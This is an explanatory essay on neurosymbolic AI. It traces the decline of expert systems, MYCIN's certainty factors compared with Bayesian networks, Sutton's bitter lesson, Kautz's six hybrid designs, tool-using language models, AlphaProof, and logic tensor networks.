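# Neurosymbolic AI researchers' view that symbolic AI was incomplete, not refuted

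## Why expert systems declined: Henry Kautz's account and the opposing one

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols, such as facts and rules, and reasons by manipulating them. It was the leading branch of artificial intelligence from the 1950s into the 1980s. Its main commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules, taken from specialists, to a narrow domain such as blood infections or computer orders. The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, and most of the field has since moved to neural networks, which are made of simple connected units whose numerical weights are learned from data.

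Suppose a doctor gives a programmer two rules:

- IF the patient has a fever AND a stiff neck, THEN suspect meningitis.
- IF there is a suspicion of meningitis, THEN order a lumbar puncture.

A nurse types in "fever" and "stiff neck". The program matches these facts to the conditions of the first rule and adds "suspect meningitis" to its facts, which triggers the rule that recommends a lumbar puncture. Anyone can see from the rules why the program recommended the test. A neural network for the same job would contain neither rule. Its developers would train it on thousands of past patients' records, adjusting its weights until its outputs matched what doctors had found. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, argued that enough structured facts and premises would eventually lead to broad intelligence, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future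 of Artificial Intelligence*.

People draw different lessons from the decline of expert systems. Some conclude that it refuted symbolic AI, because people cannot write intelligence down and were mistaken to try. Others conclude that symbolic AI was incomplete. It lacked a way to learn and a sound treatment of uncertainty, and later work could supply both. Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic representation or reasoning, tend to take the second view.

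### Kautz's summers and winters

The computer scientist Henry Kautz gave an influential version of this view in *The Third AI Summer*, his Engelmore Memorial Lecture at the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) on 10 February 2020. AI Magazine printed the lecture in 2022. Kautz describes the history of AI as a cycle of summers and winters in enthusiasm and funding, and argues that every summer left behind ideas that lasted. He rejects what he calls the cartoon history of AI, in which symbolic AI and neural networks are rival camps and one finally defeats the other.

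The slides for a later version of the talk, *The Third AI Summer* (Kautz, 2021), date AI's summers. The first ran from 1948 to 1966, driven by optimism about general problem solving. It ended when the US military research agency DARPA cut its funding after early failures in speech recognition and an autonomous tank project. In Britain, the Lighthill Report of 1973 did similar damage by arguing that AI could never overcome the combinatorial explosion of real-world problems. The second summer, from 1978 to 1987, centered on expert systems. A long winter followed, until deep learning (neural networks with many layers) started the third summer in 2012.

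These dates conflict with the oversimplified history. The perceptron, an early neural network that could learn, dates from 1958, in the same AI boom as the Logic Theorist, a symbolic program of 1956 that proved mathematical theorems. Several of the advances in search that Kautz lists fall between 1992 and 1996, well inside an AI winter. Some of them are his own work with Bart Selman, so he is not a neutral historian. Funding and sales fell more than research did during that winter. Neural networks also went through lean decades, and hardly anyone now treats those decades as a refutation.

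Expert systems also did useful work. XCON, which John McDermott began in 1978 for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out which components a customer's order needed and how they fitted together. According to the printed lecture, it cut the time needed to configure a computer from up to 90 days to about 90 minutes. So hand-written rules can work, at least in a domain as well defined as a parts catalogue. It was harder to keep such a system correct and to build the next one for a less well-defined domain.

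Kautz's slides on the second AI winter list the cost of maintaining expert systems, the collapse of the market for specialised AI workstations, and the failure of Japan's Fifth-Generation project, which had relied on hardware for the logic-programming language Prolog. He sees two technical gaps behind these problems. Expert systems handled uncertainty badly, and it was difficult to get enough correct, consistent rules out of experts and into a program, a problem known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

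### Counting the same evidence twice

A stiff neck makes meningitis more likely but does not prove it. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system for meningitis and blood infections, handled this uncertainty by attaching a number to each rule. Its developers first tried to treat the numbers as probabilities and combine them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but they gradually abandoned that interpretation, as they recount in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. They replaced it with the certainty factor, which runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). This became the standard way to manage uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

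When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the program combines them as

x + y(1 − x)

so that the rule with factor y closes a fraction y of the gap that the other left open. Now take two rules with invented numbers. If the patient complains of a stiff neck, then meningitis, 0.6. If the admission notes mention a stiff neck, then meningitis, 0.6. Either is reasonable alone. But the nurse wrote the note because the patient complained, so the two rules rest on the same evidence. The program still computes 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. Add three more rules of the same strength that fire on copies of the note, and it reaches 0.99, all from one sore neck.

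In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1985) showed what the formula assumes. Certainty factors can be interpreted probabilistically as a rescaling of the likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For evidence in favour, one such rescaling is 1 − 1/λ, so a factor of 0.6 means a ratio of 2.5. Substituting this into the combining formula gives 1 − 1/(λ₁λ₂), which means the program multiplies the two ratios. That is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether the patient has meningitis, knowing one piece doesn't help you predict the other. The rules must also form a tree, with no fact reaching a conclusion by two routes. Heckerman stressed that such assumptions rarely hold in practice.

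The error can be large enough to change a diagnosis. Suppose that 20% of the patients on a ward have meningitis, and that 75% of those patients complain of a stiff neck, against 30% of the rest. The odds of meningitis start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. A complaint multiplies them by 2.5, to 0.625, which is a probability of 38%. Counting the written note of that complaint as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 2.5 again, which raises the probability to 61% and wrongly makes meningitis appear more likely than not.

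A Bayesian network avoids this by recording where evidence comes from. It is a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain statement and each arrow for a direct dependence, with a table of probabilities at every node. Here the arrows run from meningitis (M) to complaint (C) to note (N), and the probability of all three together is

P(M) × P(C given M) × P(N given C).

The last term is the same whether or not the patient has meningitis, so it cancels once the doctor knows of the complaint, and the probability stays at 38% however many notes repeat it. The note is still useful to a doctor who has nothing else to go on. If nurses record 95% of complaints and wrongly record one for 2% of patients who have none, that doctor should put the probability of meningitis at 37.5%, just under the 38% for the complaint itself.

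A careful author could have patched the original program by merging the two rules, but would have had to find every shared source among hundreds of rules and check again whenever a colleague added a rule. Purely logical rules don't have this problem, because proving a conclusion a second time doesn't make it any more certain. Much of the appeal of rules had been that people could add them one at a time, and they lost that advantage when they had to handle uncertainty.

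Edward Shortliffe, who had devised certainty factors with Bruce Buchanan, later concluded with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks (also called Bayesian networks) overcome many of the older model's limitations and are a promising way to build expert systems. This fits the "incomplete" reading well, because a Bayesian network still has named parts that a doctor can inspect and dispute.

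A sceptic can reply that the remedy, probability, came from outside symbolic AI. A history column in Communications of the ACM describes the approaches that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s as owing "nothing whatsoever to statistics or probability". That is slightly overstated, since MYCIN's developers began with probability, but it fairly describes where they ended up. Whether probability completed symbolic AI or replaced part of it depends on what one considers essential to symbolic AI. The programme survived if the essential part was explicit, readable structure, but not if it was logic alone.

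### What Kautz concedes and what he defends

Somebody still has to supply the arrows and the numbers, and asking experts for them only moves the bottleneck. Machine learning relieved it. Kautz lists decision-tree learning (1986), which builds branching rules from examples, and inductive logic programming (1991), which looks for logical rules that fit the examples. Deep learning went further by learning hierarchies of concepts from data. Knowledge engineers had drawn these up by hand, and Kautz reproduces one of his own from 1987, about cooking, that lists spaghetti under noodles. Deep networks also capture how similar two concepts are, which in his view probability does not capture either.

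Cyc took writing rules by hand further than any other project. Doug Lenat started it in 1984 to state common sense as logical axioms, and it now holds more than 25 million of them, the journalist Nicola Jones reports in a November 2025 Nature feature, reprinted in Scientific American as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. One of Cyc's rules of thumb is that people love their children, but not all do, and everyday knowledge is full of such exceptions. The MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Jones that turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea".

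Kautz concedes that experts cannot write all the rules. Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb, two leading surveyors of the neurosymbolic field, concede the same about hand-built systems generally. Kautz makes a narrower defence, of explicit representation and combinatorial search. Explicit representation means holding knowledge as statements that many different procedures can use. Combinatorial search means searching enormous numbers of possibilities without trying each one. His main example is the 200-terabyte proof that Marijn Heule and colleagues produced in 2016 for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem asks whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all share a colour, and the proof showed that one cannot. It relied almost entirely on search and little on rules about how mathematicians think. Kautz wants to join this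 sort of ability to neural networks, and he sketches six designs for combining the two traditions.

Kautz bases his forecast that a third winter might not come on a different argument, that the world has turned out to be unreasonably predictable. He finds it surprising that "statistical monkeys at typewriters" can produce coherent prose, and his example is a passage about English-speaking unicorns by GPT-2, a 2019 language model that now looks primitive. He adds that deep learning is even less like human intelligence than an octopus is, but that this hardly matters because it works well enough to drive powerful applications. The forecast has held so far, but it concerns neural networks, so its success doesn't support the symbolic half of his case.

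### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn by trial and error), reads the same seventy years very differently. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods which exploit computation win in the end, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers nevertheless design their systems as if the supply of computation were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve them. Building in that knowledge is satisfying and helps at once, but progress then flattens because the knowledge does not grow with the hardware, and a cruder method that does grow overtakes it.

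Sutton supports this with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess researchers had tried to encode a master's understanding, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go programs took twenty years longer to reach that level, and they combined search with learning from self-play. In speech and vision, statistical learning replaced hand-made models of the vocal tract and hand-picked visual features. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think" fails over the long run.

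Kautz treats the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in expert systems as a gap that learning can fill. On Sutton's argument, the bottleneck was a symptom of getting knowledge from the wrong place, and a hybrid that keeps some hand-built parts keeps some of that problem. XCON's success is consistent with his argument, since he predicts short-term success. He has not softened his position, and in the feature that Scientific American reprinted, he says that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake."

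Still, Kautz and Sutton disagree about less than it seems. Sutton says that search and learning are the methods that scale, and search is half of what Kautz defends. Sutton's evidence is strong evidence against hand-written domain knowledge, which Kautz has mostly given up already, but it is much weaker evidence against theorem provers.

Critics have challenged Sutton's essay on this point. Scientific American cites the best chess program, Stockfish, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves, as an example of what Sutton plays down. This is a fair objection to people who quote him in favour of neural networks alone, but a weaker one to Sutton, who credits search himself.

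The fullest recent statement of the neurosymbolic case is *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), a paper by Vaishak Belle and Gary Marcus from AAAI's conference. They argue against the slogan "scaling is all you need", the idea that more data, parameters and computation will be enough, though they do not name Sutton. They begin by conceding weaknesses beyond Kautz's two gaps. They concede that purely logical AI almost never had complete knowledge of a domain, and that its users could seldom call a statement categorically true. It also had no good way to take in sensory data, since even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels can take 2²⁵⁶ different forms. They doubt that a purely expert-driven approach can cope with such data unless it leaves most of the work to neural networks.

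Neurosymbolic researchers criticise purely neural systems for, among other things, needing a lot of data, being opaque, and performing poorly when conditions differ from those in training. They also cite tests from 2022 to 2025 in which language models failed at planning and at carrying out exact procedures, but these results are now weak evidence because newer models reason far better. Their argument that neural networks can't guarantee outputs that obey constraints has held up better. A network produces a probability distribution over outputs, which doesn't rule out an output that breaks a constraint. But Belle and Marcus admit that adding logic doesn't always fix this, since a network penalised for breaking rules during training may still break them afterwards. A guarantee needs a separate component that checks the answer.

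Their best examples have such a component. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry couples a language model with a symbolic deduction engine to prove geometry theorems, and the same company's AlphaProof searches for proofs that the proof assistant Lean can check. Sutton's supporters could claim some of the credit, since AlphaGeometry's language model learned from large amounts of machine-generated data. People supplied mainly the rules of valid proof, which define a correct answer without describing how anybody thinks. Much of the disagreement is about whether supplying those rules counts as "building in".

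Whether the thesis holds also depends on what counts as neurosymbolic. Belle and Marcus include language models that call a code interpreter, though they acknowledge in a footnote that this case is debatable. Under such a broad definition, almost any successful system confirms the thesis. Jiayuan Mao, a former student of Kaelbling's, hopes instead for systems that invent their own symbols and algorithms. Sutton's argument does not rule out this neurosymbolic goal.

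### How AI researchers divide

Both sides of the press coverage rely on a survey in AAAI (2025), the report of AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research, of which Kautz was a member. The survey had 475 respondents, two thirds of them academics and about a fifth students. One question was what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more, and the other 38.2% said 25% or below.

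The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported this as "over 60 percent of researchers". But only just over 55% of the respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, so the majority was about 160 people, or a third of the sample. Of those who answered, 79% called reasoning relevant to their own research.

The survey's other famous figure concerns a different question. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Someone could believe that and have no interest in symbols if they think AI lacks, say, a body or a better learning algorithm. Scientific American seems to conflate the two questions when it describes members rejecting the idea that neural networks alone will be enough.

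The answers about symbolic techniques are hard to interpret. According to AAAI, only 23.7% of the people who took the reasoning questions thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought it must guarantee correct results. Many of those who want reasoning to be half symbolic evidently don't have a theorem prover in mind, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how much of it is symbolic.

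## Kautz's six ways to combine neural networks and symbols

Kautz's classification records which part of a system, neural or symbolic, runs it and what that part passes to the other. A percentage would miss this, because a search program that calls a neural network and a neural network that calls a search program could both be "half symbolic." In Kautz's notation, square brackets mark a subroutine, which is called by the part outside the brackets.

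Kautz's notation changed between 2020 and 2022, which can confuse readers of papers that use it. He presented five categories in 2020, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Saker, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). His 2021 slides add a sixth, a design that builds rules into a network's structure. A pipeline from a network into a symbolic reasoner was written Neuro → Symbolic in 2020, Neuro ; Symbolic in the 2021 slides and Neuro | Symbolic in the 2022 article. The article uses the arrow for a network trained on examples that symbolic rules supply. The table follows the article.

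| Design | What passes between the parts | In charge | Kautz's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| symbolic Neuro symbolic | Words become vectors, and vectors become words again | Network | Ordinary language processing |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | The search sends a position, and the network returns an estimate | Symbolic search | AlphaGo |
| Neuro \| Symbolic | The network turns an image into symbols for a reasoner | Neither, since they run in sequence | Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner |
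| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Rules supply training examples, then drop out | Network | Solving integrals |
| Neuro_{Symbolic} | Rules set the structure of the network | Network | Logic tensor networks |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | The network sends a formal problem, and a solver returns the solution | Network | A mouse in a maze |

### The designs already in use

In the arrangement Kautz calls symbolic Neuro symbolic, the input and output are symbols, and everything in between is arithmetic on vectors. A translation program, for example, takes in English words and puts out French ones. Kautz describes this arrangement as the standard operating procedure of deep learning, and ordinary language models also work this way.

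Symbols play a much larger role in AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its outer program is a tree search over legal moves and replies. At each new position, the search calls a neural network to estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win, then uses those estimates to choose which branch to extend next. After many rounds, it plays the move it has explored most. DeepMind measured the search's contribution in AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, which had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network picked moves alone. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

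Symbolic rules can also generate a neural network's training data before the program runs. In 2020 Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained a network to do integration, which is hard, on examples made by differentiation, which is easy. One can take a random expression, differentiate it by the usual rules, and store the derivative as the question and the original expression as the answer. After training on enough pairs, the network should respond to the integral of xⁿ with xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), though the network itself contains no rule of calculus. Kautz points out that nothing guarantees the answer is correct. That matters less than usual here, because anyone can differentiate the answer and check that the result matches the expression in the question.

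Logic tensor networks keep the rules and use them as templates for the network's wiring. Kautz accepts that these designs can represent hierarchies, such as what is part of what, but lists reasoning by cases as an open problem for them.

Saker and colleagues sorted 43 papers from five leading AI conferences, published between 2011 and 2020, into the original five categories. Four categories held between 9 and 13 papers each. Neuro[Symbolic] held none, which didn't surprise them, since Kautz had offered it as a goal. They found the sorting hard because the category descriptions were ambiguous. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024) likewise criticizes Kautz for explaining some categories superficially and with few examples.

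### The mouse in the maze

Neuro[Symbolic] is Kautz's favourite. It uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, effortless thinking (Type 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (Type 2). The neural network does the fast thinking and calls a symbolic solver for the slow thinking.

Suppose a mouse wants some cheese. Its neural network recognises that it is in a maze and writes down the goal Go_To(Cheese) and a map listing the squares and which ones connect. A shortest-path solver then marks every square one step from the mouse, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the cheese, at which point it has found a shortest route. It returns commands such as Forward(1), Turn left, Forward(3), which the network converts into movement. The route is guaranteed to be shortest only on the map, so if the network misses a wall, the route may be blocked in the actual maze.

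The network also needs a mechanism for calling the solver at the right time. Kautz proposes an attention schema, a simplified internal model of what the system is attending to. When attention to a concept is very high, the system decodes the concept into a symbol and adds it to the schema. The solver starts when a goal appears among those symbols.

One objection is that such a system can't be trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. But a shortest path doesn't change gradually. Opening a wall either changes the route or leaves it as it was, so there is no gradient to pass back through the solver to the weights.

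Kautz replies that nobody would want to send gradients back through "a trillion inference steps anyway". The network can learn from the solver's inputs and outputs instead, using methods such as reinforcement learning that need no gradient through the solver. The mouse tries a map, finds the cheese or doesn't, and becomes more likely to draw the kind of map that worked. OpenAI has since said that it used reinforcement learning to teach its 2025 reasoning model o3 how and when to use tools, so Kautz's reply has held up in practice. The drawback is that a single success or failure reveals little about which of fifty squares the network misread.

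Kautz concedes that the design would probably not handle reasoning by similarity. He wants it for expert reasoning, as a step towards superintelligence, and leaves common sense to the network.

### Tools Are All You Need

By 2024 Kautz thought the components needed for neurosymbolic AI already existed. Nerode and Liu (2024) printed a draft of his paper *Tools Are All You Need* in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page lists the paper as a 2025 article for AI Magazine. The abstract for his accompanying talk is titled *Neuro-symbolic AI, or Are We Already There?*. *Tools Are All You Need* doesn't use the label Neuro[Symbolic], but it describes the same division of labour, with a language model in the role of the mouse.

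Kautz gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a puzzle about three houses in a row. Alice, Bob and Charles each own one, and each house has a bird, a cat or a dog. Alice has the cat, the dog doesn't live next to the cat, and Charles lives to the right of Alice. GPT-4 considered two arrangements, one of them correct, but chose the other, which puts the dog next to the cat.

He then wrote a prompt explaining how to call a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a formula made of statements joined by AND, OR and NOT and looks for a way to make it true. GPT-4 turned the puzzle into 18 elementary statements, such as OwnerAisAlice, and a formula linking them. The solver put Alice and the cat in house A, Charles and the bird in B, and Bob and the dog in C, and GPT-4 reported this in English.

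Kautz calls the translation perfect, but the formula has two solutions. It lets Charles live anywhere to Alice's right, so he and Bob can swap houses without breaking a clue. A satisfiability solver stops at the first solution it finds. To check for another, someone has to add a clause that rules out the first and run the solver again. The solver solved the formula correctly, but the user got one of two possible answers as if it were the only one.

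GPT-4 also mistranslated the paper's other puzzles. In one about four ambassadors, it left out the unstated assumption that no two of them share a tie colour or a speciality. In another, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not, and the question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. GPT-4 added the conclusion to the list of facts, which could show only that it might be true. To prove it, one adds the opposite and checks that no solution remains. None does, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Kautz had listed this kind of reasoning by cases as an open problem for networks with rules in their wiring, and the solver does it easily once the formula is right.

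GPT-4 got both formulas right only after Kautz wrote further prompts, one describing this family of puzzles and one explaining proof by contradiction. He wants researchers to develop such prompts systematically for many kinds of problem. This looks like the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck again, except that the knowledge is written in English instead of rules. Newer models need much less of this prompting and can solve puzzles of this size without a solver, so the case study is now poor evidence that language models need a solver.

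The argument from efficiency has held up better. Kautz grants that a neural network could in principle carry out any algorithm but thinks it "computationally perverse" to implement a theorem prover in one. The software engineer Marc Brooker makes the same point about everyday tasks. A language model can write a line of Python that counts the letter r in a word, and Brooker (2025) argues that combining a model with code in this way is often orders of magnitude more efficient, even when the model could do the task alone.

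Kautz goes much further and says that a language model with reasoning tools is sufficient for true intelligence. He means this literally, but three puzzles are not enough evidence for it.

Still, tool calling implements most of his sixth design. TU Wien's 2026 course *Neurosymbolic AI* describes a loop in which the model emits a request, an external tool runs, and the model receives the result and decides whether to call again. The course calls this "exactly where the neurosymbolic bridge is built". The attention schema is missing, since the model writes its request as text. A code interpreter also fits the design less closely than a solver does, because it does no search of its own and only executes what the model wrote. The amount of symbolic reasoning therefore depends on the program. A program that searches every arrangement of houses does a lot, while one that only prints an answer the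 model has already guessed does none.

### Did symbols find the answer or check it?

Mathematics is the best place to see what the symbolic part contributes, because proofs have exact rules and the recent results are spectacular.

AlphaGeometry does much of its proof-finding with a symbolic deduction engine, which derives everything it can from the given diagram. If that doesn't reach the goal, a language model adds a point or a line, and the engine tries again. Trieu Trinh and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that the engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems and the combination solved 25. The engine also generated the proofs on which the language model trained. AlphaGeometry therefore combines at least two designs, the one Kautz illustrates with integrals and a back-and-forth between network and reasoner that none of his types quite describes.

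In AlphaProof, a network proposes the next step of a proof, and the proof assistant Lean either rejects the step or applies it and returns what remains to be proved. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, cites AlphaProof as a language model whose outputs a proof assistant checks. This understates the role of Lean, which responds throughout the search and also supplied the reward in training. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

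A year later, at the 2025 Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English, without a proof assistant, and human experts graded them. Formal methods may have helped in training, which both companies have published little about. But no symbolic solver found or checked these proofs, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that mathematics at this level requires one.

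OpenAI's November 2026 result on the Fourier transform, the calculation that breaks a signal into its frequencies, again used a checker. OpenAI proved that the fast Fourier transform (FFT), the usual way to do this calculation, takes more operations than necessary. Andreas Maier, in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026), reports that the proof is machine-checked in Lean. The finished proof doesn't show whether Lean also helped to find the result, because a Lean file looks much the same whether the idea came from a search inside Lean or from a model that wrote it in English and formalised it later.

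These results favour using explicit symbols more for verification than for discovery. Symbolic verification is useful, and increasingly so, because long machine-written proofs are tedious for people to read. But it is a narrower use than Kautz had in mind when he defended combinatorial search.

### What counts as neurosymbolic

Gary Marcus thinks his side has won the argument. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he wrote that the cutting edge was "finally, if quietly and without public acknowledgement, tilting towards neurosymbolic AI". But in December 2025 d'Avila Garcez, who has worked on the subject for more than twenty years, looked at the same products and wrote that the industry's leaders had not adopted neurosymbolic AI as mainstream.

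They disagree because they draw the boundary in different places. Kautz's first type is the least demanding and includes any network that reads and writes symbols. D'Avila Garcez says a language model isn't neurosymbolic just because its inputs and outputs are symbols, or because somebody programmed it in Python. He does include agents that execute the code they write, because executing code manipulates the symbols themselves. This is in tension with his remark about the industry, which was selling coding agents by then. But he adds that the safety worries about such agents come from running code without a formal semantics, an exact account of what its symbols mean, and he wants neurosymbolic AI to supply one.

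Requiring such a semantics would make the test even stricter. Mättas and colleagues describe the field's usual aim as combining what networks perceive with "explicit, inspectable representations and operators". Lean clearly qualifies, but an improvised script may not, even if anyone can read it.

| What the definition requires | Language model alone (2025 Olympiad) | Language model running its own code | AlphaProof |
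|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols as input and output | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Manipulation of symbols outside the network | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| Symbols with a formal semantics | Doesn't count | Depends on the code | Counts |

Under the loosest definition, even the 2025 Olympiad results count as a success for neurosymbolic AI. Under the middle definition, they are a counterexample, and coding agents are the main evidence in favour. Under the strictest, the evidence comes only from theorem proving and a few similar fields. It is good evidence, but it covers much less of what people use AI for.

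Researchers have used "neurosymbolic" for models that call tools for at least as long as ChatGPT has existed, so they didn't stretch the label only after tool use began to succeed. *Behavior Cloned Transformers are Neurosymbolic Reasoners*, which a PEARLS Lab lecture dates to 2022, describes models that called a calculator, a sorting program and a navigation tool while playing text games.

Marcus's evidence has a different weakness, since it is hard to tell what the symbols contributed. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, without tools, and 38.6% with Python and internet access. The gain is large, but some of it may come from looking things up rather than from better reasoning, and the figures don't separate the two.

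Marcus makes the same claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a later essay, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He describes its core as in large part one big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, and says the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. But ordinary software, such as payroll programs, also uses conditionals. XCON's rules stated what its authors knew about computer parts, whereas branches that decide which tool to run next may contain almost no knowledge of the program the agent is trying to fix. The claim about scaling could at least be tested by running the same conditional with an older, smaller model, giving the newest model only a bare loop and a command line, and comparing how many bugs each fixes.

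## Garcez and Lamb's surveys: translating between logic and neural networks

Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb study how an algorithm can translate logical rules into a neural network, or a trained network back into rules. This connects the two more closely than when a language model calls a tool, since the model and the tool stay separate. They describe this work in *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave*, a survey that they posted in December 2020 and published in a journal in 2023.

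Like Kautz, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb have given up on hand-built expert systems. But they object to treating such systems as the whole of symbolic AI, as they think the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton tends to do. That definition leaves out symbolic machine learning, such as decision trees, and logics much richer than if-then rules, including logics of time and logics in which later evidence can overturn a conclusion.

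They are right about the history, but that history makes the "incomplete" reading harder to state. Symbolic AI had ways to learn by 1991, but these didn't prevent its decline. It still lacked a good way to learn from images and sound.

The survey also attributes slow progress to research communities working separately. The evidence for this is weak. Researchers built systems that combined rules and networks in the 1990s, including one of d'Avila Garcez's own, and these did not become dominant. Deep learning needed large data sets and fast chips, which more collaboration between the two communities would not have supplied.

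d'Avila Garcez and Lamb recast the dispute between neural and symbolic AI as a choice of representation. A localist representation, which suits reasoning, has one identifiable unit or symbol per concept. A distributed representation spreads a concept over a vector of numbers, which suits learning. In *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019) had already described how translating between logic and neural networks might help both. Learning could make symbolic systems less brittle, and rules could give a network knowledge missing from its data.

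### A rule as a neuron

Take the rule that fever (A) and a stiff neck (B) imply suspected meningitis (C). Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron for C multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant (its bias), and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero. Weights of 1 and 1 with a bias of −1.5 reproduce the rule:

| Fever | Stiff neck | Total | Suspect meningitis? |
|---|---|---|---|
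| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | No |

Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, give a general method that produces these numbers. Each condition that must be true gets a weight of 1, and each that must be false gets −1. The bias is 0.5 minus the number of conditions that must be true.

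A second neuron can represent the order for a lumbar puncture, with a weight of 1 from C and a bias of −0.5. The network's first update switches on C and the next switches on the second neuron, just as the expert system fired one rule after the other. CILP, a system that d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha published in 1999, builds whole networks this way. If applying the rules repeatedly leads to a stable set of conclusions, the network settles on the same set.

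To train such a network, researchers replace the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve so that gradient descent can adjust the weights. Suppose that training moves the weights to 1 and 0.4 and the bias to −0.9. Fever alone now gives a total of 0.1, so the neuron's output indicates suspected meningitis for every feverish patient, and the rule no longer requires its other condition.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, admit that rules put in this way may disappear with further training, and that no theorem protects the useful ones. They want rules to be open to revision, partly because Sutton's examples show what happens to systems whose built-in knowledge is too rigid. This makes a rule a first guess, which is a much humbler job than it had in an expert system.

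### A rule as a penalty

A logic tensor network is penalised during training whenever it breaks a rule, but the rules do not set its initial weights. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb place the rules in the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Kautz's description of the rules as templates for the network's wiring is therefore misleading.

In *Logic Tensor Networks*, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) allow a statement to be partly true and use a neural network to compute its truth value, between 0 and 1. For example, a network could take pictures of two handwritten digits and output how true it is that the first digit is greater. The rule for any three digits X, Y and Z is that if X > Y and Y > Z, then X > Z. For three particular pictures, the network might give 0.9 for X being greater than Y and 0.8 for Y being greater than Z, but only 0.3 for X being greater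 than Z.

One common choice is to multiply values for AND and subtract from 1 for NOT. "If P then Q" then has the truth value

1 − P(1 − Q).

Here P is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and Q is 0.3, so the rule is 1 − 0.72 × 0.7 = 0.496 true, and the penalty is the remaining 0.504. Raising the third output to 0.4 would reduce the penalty to 0.432, so gradient descent raises that output.

Lowering the first output from 0.9 to 0.8 would also cut the penalty, to 0.448. A network that denied every comparison would never break the rule. To discourage this, developers usually add the penalty to the ordinary error on labelled examples. Even so, d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn of "reasoning shortcuts", in which a network satisfies the rules with an interpretation nobody intended.

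The rule is supposed to hold for all digits, but training can check it only on the pictures available. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives a standard formula for "for all" over n examples with truth values u₁ to uₙ:

1 − [((1 − u₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − uₙ)ᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The number p sets how strict "for all" is. Suppose two other triples of pictures satisfy the rule perfectly. With p = 1, the formula is a plain average and the "for all" statement is 0.832 true. With p = 2, its truth value falls to 0.709, and as p grows it approaches 0.496, the value of the worst case, whereas in ordinary logic one exception makes the statement false.

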